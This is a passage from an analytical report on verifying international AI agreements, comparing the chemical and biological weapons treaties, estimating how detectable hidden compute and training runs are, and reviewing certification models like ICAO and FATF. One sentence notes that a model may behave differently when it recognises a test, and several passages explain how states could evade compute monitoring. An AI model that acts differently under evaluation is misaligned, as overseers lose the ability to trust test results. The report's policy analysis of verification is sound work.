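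The draft would create one body to review scientific advances and another to promote peaceful cooperation. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes continuing disputes between states that want easier access to materials and technology and states that defend their right to refuse exports. According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had objected to the draft's general direction in recent sessions.

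The members' only agreement on verification is that the 2027 review conference should create another group to discuss it. In February they argued over whether to mention "possible legally-binding measures". The United States wanted the discussion to focus on the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction, while many others wanted a wider scope. By August they had agreed on most of the topics for that discussion, but the United States was still questioning the words "legally-binding".

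The working group's last session opened on December 7, 2026, with a video message from António Guterres urging agreement that week, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, had warned in August that failure could undo years of work. Even if the group reached agreement, the convention would still have no inspectors for years.

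### Why only one treaty has inspectors

The most important technical difference is probably the quantity needed to kill many people. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a tonne of sarin spread over Washington on a calm, clear night would kill 3,000 to 8,000 people, while 100 kg of anthrax spores would kill one to three million, more than 3,000 times as many per kilogram. These figures assume expert preparation and spraying. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its earlier attempt to spread anthrax caused no known illness, partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain.

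Germs also multiply. A gram of bacteria that doubles 20 times becomes about a tonne, and a fast-growing species could in principle do this within a day, given enough tanks and nutrients. A state therefore doesn't need a large stockpile, so inspectors could learn little by weighing what it has.

Converting a civilian plant to weapons production is usually faster in biology too. A vaccine maker's fermenters could grow a dangerous germ with little alteration, while many chemical plants would need corrosion-resistant equipment and better containment to make nerve agent safely. The difference is one of degree, because some chemical plants already switch between many small batches.

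The spread of biotechnology matters mainly because a small site can be used to do great harm. There are far more chemical plants than the OPCW can visit, but it can ignore most of the small ones at modest risk, which a biological inspectorate could not do. Around 2000, a Pentagon agency built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial parts to see how easily someone could do so. The plant cost about $1.6 million and grew a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium.

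Industry helped widen the gap between the two regimes. American chemical manufacturers took part in trial inspections and supported the chemical convention. They wanted to protect their reputation, and they stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members. American drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol because these could expose a production strain or process worth a great deal. The technology explains part of this contrast, but chemical firms also had more to gain from their country joining.

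States accepted a biological ban without verification because the weapons seemed to have little military value. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. Officials considered them slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons for deterrence. They thought the military balance would barely change if a rival cheated. But armies had used chemical weapons in battle, and each superpower held tens of thousands of tonnes of them. The superpowers wanted proof of compliance before giving them up, and governments took until 1992 to agree on how to provide it. The Soviet biological programme exposed the danger in the American reasoning, since the Soviet Union evidently valued these weapons more highly than the United States did.

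Timing may also explain part of the difference. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections in the early 1970s and accepted them in 1987, so a chemical treaty from 1972 might have lacked inspectors too. The biological protocol failed a decade after the Cold War, which suggests that the technology matters apart from timing. But a new American administration sceptical of several arms treaties had just taken office, so this inference is uncertain.

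The biological weapons ban is a good test of the earlier prediction that a ban alone will fail when a violation could do great harm and others can neither notice it in time nor tell it from lawful work. The Soviet case fits that prediction. However, CBW Events points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. The convention's effect is hard to judge because many states never wanted the weapons and supplier countries also restrict exports of equipment and pathogens. The ban may well have made most states more reluctant to acquire the weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme.

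### What five agreements can teach

Wasil and colleagues studied the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. They recommend strong inspection powers and expect states to tolerate more intrusive inspections when those states see a greater danger. They also warn that consensus rules can cause gridlock, as when Russia blocked updates to Wassenaar's control lists. For AI, they suggest either a US-Chinese agreement that borrows from START or a wider body that gives leading AI powers extra weight. The OPCW already reserves some council seats for countries with advanced chemical industries.

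Five cases cannot show which of these features matter, because the agreements differ in technology, membership, date and means of enforcement all at once. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so at least 27 combinations would have no example. The sample also leaves out technologies on which states never reached an agreement.

If states accept inspections only where the technology makes violations easy to find, inspected treaties will look successful even when the inspectors add little. Wasil and colleagues say the power to hold challenge inspections has played a crucial role in the chemical convention's effectiveness, but this is difficult to establish because states have never used that power. The biological convention also counts against their expectation that greater danger leads states to accept greater openness. Biological weapons could kill far more people than chemical weapons,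 yet states have accepted much less inspection of them.

These cases are more useful for ruling out claims than for proving them. Inspections take place under the Chemical Weapons Convention even though the civilian chemical industry is large and the ban is defined by purpose, so neither feature makes inspections impossible. But inspections don't guarantee compliance, since Syria violated the convention while subject to them.

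### Where frontier AI resembles each

| Feature | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does purpose define a violation? | Yes | Yes | Yes for bans on harmful uses, no for limits on compute |
| Can a small amount become a large one? | Only with tonnes of ingredients | Yes, because germs multiply | Yes, because people can copy model weights |
| Does dangerous work need a large site? | Usually, for military quantities | No | Yes for frontier training, often no for misusing an existing model |
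| Can inspectors ask a narrow question? | Yes, whether a listed chemical is present | Less often, because many dangerous germs also occur in nature or in lawful research | Yes about the size of a training run, rarely about its purpose |

Until a model is trained, frontier AI is more like chemistry, because training needs a large site and a great deal of equipment. An inspectorate could therefore set a threshold and ignore most smaller users. Once the weights exist, AI is more like biology, because anyone who obtains them can copy them. The comparison is imperfect because running many copies still takes many chips, but a single copy may be enough for some kinds of harm.

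Given this division, states could borrow different rules for each stage. They could inspect large training sites under something like managed access, and extend a general ban on harmful uses to models and methods that don't yet exist. The ban alone would probably do little to stop a party determined to break it.

AI companies have valuable methods to hide, so they may respond to inspection more like drug companies than chemical manufacturers. Managed access would protect those methods best if an inspector had to check only one fact, such as whether a training run had exceeded an agreed amount of compute, and much less well if the inspector had to decide what the model was for.

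## Which violations of an AI agreement could be detected

An AI agreement might forbid states from building a data centre, training a model above a certain size, copying a model or putting one in a weapon. These acts leave very different traces. A large data centre needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, while a thief might carry out a model on a portable drive. The table ranks seven violations from the easiest to detect to the hardest. The last four are about equally hard to detect, and their order could change with the wording of the agreement.

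| Violation | What outsiders might see | What stays hidden | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large data centre | Construction, cooling equipment, power demand, chip purchases | What the owner will compute there | High now |
| A large training run | Thousands of chips drawing power for months | Whether the work is training at all | Fair now, high if owners cooperate |
| Forbidden use of declared chips | Power use and network traffic, if the owner allows measurement | Code, data and purpose | Low now, possibly high with new equipment |
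| Small-scale further training | Records of chip sales or rentals | Almost everything else | Low |
| Theft or transfer of model weights | An unusual flow of data, or an insider's report | Every copy made afterwards | Low |
| Algorithmic research | Who works for whom, and who stops publishing | Ideas and small experiments | Low, and dependent on informants |
| Covert military use | Perhaps its effects in a war | Which model the army used, and for what | Very low |

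### What a large site gives away

Researchers measure the capacity of computing sites in "H100-equivalents", after a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can detect most sites of this size or larger, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

Heat is the main clue that a building holds AI chips. Ten thousand chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

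The 10 MW threshold is based on a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's software for spotting data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is limited evidence and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings do not. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so the records alone can't show that a site is for AI. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have at most 13 false alarms to follow up. A 100-chip site uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer. There are millions of those customers, and the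 same test applied to two million of them would produce 20,000 false alarms.

Sales records cover more chips than satellite images do. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it has located hold only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, and a government with access to permits, informants and intercepted messages would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is roughly the most that a hidden cluster could contain.

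New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. If a registry covered every new chip from the day an agreement began, inspectors would have to search only once for hidden chips made before then, but if new chips were smuggled, they would have to keep searching.

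All these estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare any training run of more than 10^26 operations. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's top speed, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed is

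10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000.

These chips would draw about 29 MW, nearly three times the level below which satellite images are unreliable. A violator could use 10,000 chips instead, but the run would take 290 days, giving the other parties more time to notice and respond.

Fewer chips will be needed to train a model with a given capability as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, a model with the same capability would become much easier to train in secret.

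| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Power | What the site would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | A data centre with distinctive cooling |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 4.8 MW | Below the reliable range of satellite images |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 0.8 MW | An ordinary commercial building |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 0.13 MW | One or two shipping containers |

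The run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about seven months. Even if progress were half as fast, at threefold a year, this would take only about a year.

The average rate may not apply to an 800-chip run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites evidence that several of the most important algorithmic advances bring different benefits in small training runs than in large ones. An agreement that restricted research would also slow the decline. But violators might also split a run among sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that training spread over many distant data centres will work almost as well as training in one. If so, the 29,000 chips could occupy 290 sites of 100 chips each, none of which would stand out.

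A threshold of 10^26 operations is already too high to cover much of the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the compute used to train these models had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably infer a model's training compute from the model itself, even when millions of people use it.

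Proposed agreements set very different limits on training compute. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, two proposals would prohibit training runs above 10^27 operations and one would prohibit those above 10^25. The superintelligence agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 sets the limit at 10^24, requires monitoring from 10^22, and covers clusters as small as 16 H100s. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^24 in about two and a half years. A lower limit therefore stays effective for longer, but nobody could find an undeclared 16-chip cluster from outside, so enforcing the limit would depend almost entirely on knowing where the chips went when they were sold.

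The million untraced chips matter more as the threshold falls. Under the assumptions above, they could support about 34 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations, and more than 1,200 runs of equal capability two years later. Most of their owners probably have no interest in breaking an agreement, but a single owner would be enough to break it.

### Checking declared chips without seeing their secrets

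Inspectors who have located a cluster still have to find out what it does. They can tell from its power draw that it is busy, but they learn little about the task. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't reliably check compliance with rules on computing by watching from outside, so the owner has to cooperate. Owners will cooperate only if inspectors do not learn the weights, the training data or the methods.

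As Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the basic idea, one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other party only the result and proof that it ran the right program on the right data.

Harack and colleagues outline how inspectors might check the work done in a data centre. Equipment at the site computes a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from each piece of data that goes in or out. The code doesn't reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different code. The owner hands over the codes while the work is under way. Later the inspectors choose some of the work to examine, and the owner loads the corresponding data into a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Software that both sides have reviewed confirms that the data match the codes, then tests whether the work complied with the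 agreement, and only the result of that test leaves the neutral data centre.

The codes are useful only if every piece of work receives one. *Network taps*, devices that record the data passing through a cable, are one way to make the record complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing them on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The owner would then have to show that its declared work accounts for all the recorded traffic. The paper does not cover undeclared data centres.

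Inspectors can also rerun samples of the declared work. Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 segments, and the owner has lied about 100 of them. If inspectors rerun 300 randomly chosen segments, they have a 95% chance of including at least one of the false ones. The owner can't prepare for the check because it handed over the codes before learning which segments the inspectors would choose. For the 29,000-chip run above, the reruns would take 3% of the original computing, or about 870 chips for 100 days. A company that can pay for the run can afford the reruns, but someone has to build the trusted cluster first.

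Another approach relies on the chips. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted while a program uses it and lets the chip issue a signed statement, called an attestation, of what it ran. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this feature is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount. It also requires one side to trust the other side's suppliers. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, so neither a Chinese inspector of an American chip nor an American inspector of a Chinese one could rule out a hidden function. Devices outside the chip can be simpler and use older manufacturing methods, so both sides can more easily examine them or even make them together.

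Power meters could reveal computing that the owner left out of its declarations, unless the amount falls within the margin of error. If inspectors can account for a cluster's activity only to within 3%, the owner of 100,000 chips could divert 3,000 of them unnoticed. In 100 days those chips could perform about 10^25 operations. After about 15 months of progress in the example above, that would be enough to match today's 10^26-operation run. An owner could therefore hide more within the same percentage error as data centres grow and algorithms improve.

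In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine such methods into six layers. One uses security features in the chips, two use external devices (network taps and sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. They designed each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own once fully developed.

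To conclude that a state is complying, inspectors have to establish four things: that the models and outputs were produced as declared, that they pass the agreed tests, that the known data centres did no other work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose whichever of these is hardest to check. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations and 90% of secret work at known sites, but only 30% of hidden sites. A careful violator would build a hidden site, so p, the chance of detection, would be 0.3, and even perfect network taps would not raise it. That would be too low to deter a violation in the earlier example where a state stood to gain 100, even with a reward of 70 and a sanction of 30.

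More layers of detection help if they address the weak point and fail independently. Three such layers that each find 30% of hidden sites would together find about 66%. But whistleblower programmes and interviews can easily fail together, because the loyalty or fear that keeps an employee from reporting a secret project will also make that employee lie about it in an interview.

Harack and colleagues give several reasons why rules on how people use a finished model are harder to check than rules on training. Records of use contain far more private information, and most methods of proving that a model produced a certain answer take many times longer than producing it. The same request can also be lawful or criminal depending on who makes it. To reduce the work, inspectors could check a random sample of exchanges. If they checked 1%, they would quickly catch a state that ran millions of forbidden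 requests, but they would have a 99% chance of missing a single one, so sampling is not enough when one answer could help someone make a weapon.

If none of these methods gives a clear answer, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. They treat this last resort as proof that the problem of declared chips can be solved technically, and they set aside questions of law and sovereignty. Those questions may well decide whether the proposal could be used in practice, since neither the United States nor China seems likely to let foreign inspectors switch off its leading data centres over an ambiguous reading.

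### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 what states could verify at once and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable at once? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
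| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The most important change is in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues think that a concentrated effort might produce external devices within several months, but that new chip features would take several years to design, manufacture and install in a meaningful share of the world's data centres. They also say work would have to start at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification. Their forecast depends on political will, so it is more an estimate of what engineers could do than a prediction of what governments will have.

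Other experts disagree widely about verification built into hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some estimate it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Even if it cost several times the optimistic estimate, that would be small compared with the price of a frontier data centre, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The Board suggests starting with methods that need no new chips, such as reports from developers and audit trails that are hard to forge. Companies that rent out computing power could also check that a developer had given notice of a large training run before supplying the chips, though the developer might respond by renting in a country that does not take part in the agreement.

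By mid-2026 engineers had begun small trials of verification methods. Amodo describes its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a second test bed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo is a hardware firm that works on these devices, so it stands to benefit from optimism about them, and its pilot is thousands of times smaller than a frontier cluster. Governments will probably learn more from the attacks on Lucid's test bed, since a treaty needs methods that work even when someone tries to cheat.

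Baker and colleagues are also cautious. They sketched a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to evade the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are.

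Chinese and Western researchers have begun to discuss verification between the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement would matter most. Their joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24, 2026, distinguishes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Of the methods discussed so far, audits and interviews seem to fit the first approach, cryptographic evidence the second, and monitored chips or data centres the third. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies.

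Rivals may find it easier to cooperate on verification tools than on the limits those tools would check. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for research that would neither reveal secrets nor improve a rival's AI, and identify verification methods as one of the more suitable areas. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. Joint work would also ease the worry about hidden functions, because each side would have helped design the device that monitors it, but it would not remove that worry. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner might plant a back door in equipment developed together.

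Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that cooperation should come before rebuilding trust, contrary to the usual advice, because Cold War arms control relied on verification when there was little trust. Dong writes that Beijing sees tests based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington is not much reassured by safety pledges that outsiders can't check. Dong wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, with cryptography protecting model weights and trade secrets. This is one scholar's opinion and does not commit the Chinese government, but it suggests that confidential verification has some appeal on both sides.

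### Violations that need few chips or none

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a new task. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would prohibit fine-tuning that uses more than 10^23 operations, which 29 chips could perform in 100 days under the earlier assumptions. Inspectors could check for it at declared sites in much the same way as for a large training run, but elsewhere they would have little evidence. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly because checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on ordinary companies and even home computers. They concede that this leaves a gap, since a frontier model may be dangerous even without a large deployment.

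Anyone who wants to fine-tune a frontier model secretly must first obtain its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive but is large enough to show up in a site's outgoing traffic if sent over the network. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features and network taps might allow a developer to prove that a model's weights had not been moved. For example, the weights could remain encrypted except on approved chips. This would work better against theft than against a deliberate transfer, because a developer that fears theft wants the protection to succeed and will report a breach, at least to its own government. A state that secretly passes a model to an ally has no such motive. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a piece of data.

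Algorithmic research leaves even less physical evidence. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100 chips' worth of computing capacity, or about 10^21 operations in total. Eight of these chips could do that much work in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

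Investigators have a better chance of detecting the people involved. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for investigators to concentrate on. The paper lists 28 measures, including interviews, search warrants, sting operations and full-time auditors inside the leading companies. American regulators have stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Money can also encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers in a dictatorship would need more than money, so Scher suggests offering asylum to their whole family.

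An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so a secret programme would eventually have to run bigger and more visible tests. Fear of punishment would also discourage many researchers. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. These arguments apply best to individuals and companies, because researchers on a secret government project would have legal protection, official funding and perhaps no way to leave.

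AI systems already do a growing share of this research, which weakens the approach. Unlike a scientist, a copy of a model can't expose a violation by confiding in colleagues or seeking asylum, and it is much harder to find. Scher points out that people would object less to close surveillance of AI systems than of scientists, but inspectors can only monitor systems whose location they know.

Covert military use is the hardest violation to detect. If the rule forbids armies from using certain models, an army could break it by running a commercial model on chips it already owns, in buildings closed to foreigners, and few people would need to know. Baker and colleagues suggest that limiting training data, such as data about weapons, might restrict the largest military models, but note that small models often suffice for narrow military tasks.

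Harack and colleagues find serious problems with several ways to verify rules on AI in weapons. A state could open a weapon to show that the AI has no control over the trigger, but almost any detail of the design could help an enemy defeat it. The state could prove that a weapon contains an approved model, but then replace the model in the next software update. A weapon might also record commitments to its actions, which the state would open to inspection after the war. That would protect secrets while they matter most and make it risky to lie later. But the other side would learn of a violation only after the war, and a state that expected to win might not care about being caught then.

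### Which rules escape the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe's claim that AI falls into the "dead zone" for arms control depends on the assumption that inspectors would have to look inside AI systems and would learn too much by doing so. Confidential verification challenges the second part of that assumption. If software examines the data and reports only whether the owner kept the rule, the chance of detection can rise while inspectors learn almost nothing else.

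This works best for a rule on the size or content of training runs at declared data centres. Such a rule applies whatever the model's purpose, and the methods protect secrets that inspectors would otherwise see. A duty to test a model before release could benefit too, although passing a test proves only that the model passed it. Dong notes, as Rost did, that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Baker and colleagues stress that deciding which rules would make AI safer is a separate and unsolved problem.

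A rival could still use a registry of chips to choose targets in a war, and Iran's experience with nuclear inspections suggests that states will notice this risk. Harack and colleagues propose that armed forces put monitored computers in containers and move them to undisclosed places, so that inspectors could check what the computers were doing without knowing where they were. This is still only an idea. An army would also have to accept a device partly designed by its rival inside its own computing system, and believe that the device could not report its position.

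Privacy-protecting checks do not help with the other violations, because inspectors cannot run them on a hidden cluster, a stolen copy of a model or an experiment on eight chips. These violations first have to be detected, and the best available tools for that are informants, intelligence and control over the supply of chips. Rules on military use remain in the dead zone because inspectors cannot identify the forbidden use from outside and cannot get close enough to check it without exposing the weapon. Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion is therefore too broad for AI as a whole, but it still holds for the military uses that most concerned them.

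Even in the favourable cases, detection depends on timing. Harack and colleagues allow up to five years to make data-centre rules verifiable, but satellites could no longer reliably detect the hypothetical training run above after seven months, and after two years it would look like an ordinary commercial load. By the time states have the equipment to check declared sites, a violator might no longer need a site large enough to find. A registry of new chips gains most from an early start, because chips sold before it exists become the hidden stock that inspectors later have to search for.

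## Standards, certification and incident reporting

Governments can agree on how developers should behave even when they can't yet verify limits on training. They can adopt a common test for dangerous abilities, or promise to warn each other of accidents, without letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

### A profession polices itself

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different species. They feared, for example, that a bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed that the work could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened microbes that could not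 survive outside them.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these rules into guidelines that its grant recipients had to follow. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval, he lost federal funding. Most companies also followed the guidelines, although they did not depend on those grants. The guidelines placed little burden on them, especially after research suggested that the experiments were safer than Berg's group had feared and the institutes relaxed the rules.

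Professional norms restrained scientists much less where the gain from ignoring them was large. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering to try to make germs resist antibiotics. Other biologists could not disapprove of work they had never heard about, and the state that paid for it wanted the weapons. Ambition can also lead scientists to ignore norms. He Jiankui, who created the gene-edited babies, also worked in secret. His peers condemned him only after the births, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

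AI companies have made similar promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks before the next summit in February 2025. Some missed the deadline and faced no penalty beyond criticism.

### Auditing governments instead of companies

A standard has more force if countries that ignore it lose some trade. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body sets minimum rules and audits whether each government enforces them on its own companies. Other governments then restrict trade with countries that fail the audit. The international body doesn't need to inspect most companies itself because it checks their regulators.

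Aviation has the most developed system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for aircraft, crews and air traffic control. Since 1999 its auditors have examined whether each government has the laws, inspectors and procedures to enforce these standards. ICAO can't ground airlines, but its members can bar them from their airports. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people, and two years later the United States began assessing foreign aviation authorities itself. If an authority fails, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. This restricts well-run airlines too, so they have a reason to press their government for better oversight.

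In 2015, for example, ICAO published a "significant safety concern" about Thailand's aviation authority. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating that December. Thailand replaced its regulator and recertified its airlines. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore its rating until 2025.

The system is weaker when the fault lies with a leading country. Most aviation authorities largely relied on American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing. A certifier of AI regulators would face the same danger, because the countries with the most capable regulators will probably also have the companies with the most influence over those regulators.

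In shipping, an owner can choose which country's flag a vessel flies, and that country is mainly responsible for enforcing safety rules on it. Some countries compete for owners by imposing few requirements. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, writes the rules but did not make audits of its members compulsory until 2016. Most of the pressure to comply came from ports. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships systematically. Their group now ranks flags by how often it detains their ships, inspects ships under low-ranked flags more often, and bans persistent offenders. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest registries open to foreign owners, have ranked among the better flags for years.

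That pressure works only on owners who need those ports. A "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers carries Russian and Iranian oil under the flags of lax registries, and sometimes under false flags, to buyers who apply little scrutiny.

### Does a bad listing change behaviour?

The best evidence on certification comes from finance. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Member governments evaluate one another against its 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers. Countries with serious gaps go on a "grey list". North Korea, Iran and Myanmar are on a harsher "black list". The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks elsewhere consult it when deciding whom to deal with.

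Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed countries were quicker to pass laws against terrorist financing that met FATF's standard, and she attributed much of the effect to market pressure. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), written by Kida and Paetzold for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The problems that lead FATF to list a country might drive investors away on their own. Kida and Paetzold tried to adjust for this, but the true effect of listing could well be smaller.

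Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still implemented them poorly. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested firms' compliance directly for *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients, and asked for companies whose owners could not be traced. Nearly half the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States.

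This is what we would expect if listing works by threat, since the small havens faced the threat and nobody could cut the United States off from world finance. It is a bad sign for AI governance, because the two countries that matter most are also the hardest to threaten.

### The International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modelled on these three bodies. It would certify states and leave national regulators to deal with the companies. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those states.

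Each member would rather leave punishment to the others, and the proposal is meant to prevent this. After a transition period, a state could keep its certificate only if its own law contained the trade restrictions. Members would then punish violations by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so. A government that feared retaliation could still apply its law slowly.

Trager and colleagues expect their design to expose fewer secrets than international inspection of companies. An auditor would mostly need to see a regulator's legal powers, staff and enforcement records. Countries too small to build a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, and countries with leading laboratories could use their own staff. The organisation would need safeguards against members who tried to use its monitoring to obtain a laboratory's technology.

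This arrangement depends on the national regulator wanting to find violations. An aviation authority usually does, since it has nothing to gain from a crash. A government that hopes its companies will win an AI race may prefer not to look closely. Outsiders would have to rely on that government's own inspection reports to judge how closely it had looked.

The organisation would cover only civilian AI, meaning all AI except what is built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues consider military arms control desirable but expect it to be slow. They expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector, because companies do most frontier development. They also hope civilian rules will serve as a trial for procedures that armed forces might accept later.

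Aviation and shipping have a similar exemption. ICAO's founding treaty excludes military, customs and police aircraft, and the main safety rules at sea exclude warships. The exemption does little harm there because a fighter is easy to tell apart from an airliner. With AI, the same model can serve both civilian and military customers. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI by who builds it, but elsewhere in the same paper they define it by where it is used. If a company builds a general-purpose model and an army later uses it to choose targets, the model is civilian by the first definition and military by the second.

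A drafter could settle that by certifying the model when it is developed and leaving its later use to other agreements. It is harder to stop a government from placing a project under its defence ministry to escape the rules. Even without such evasion, the exemption would cover more systems if states take more direct control of AI as it becomes more powerful, as Emery-Xu and colleagues expect. The most dangerous systems could then fall outside a certification system that otherwise works well.

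### Laws that a certifier could audit

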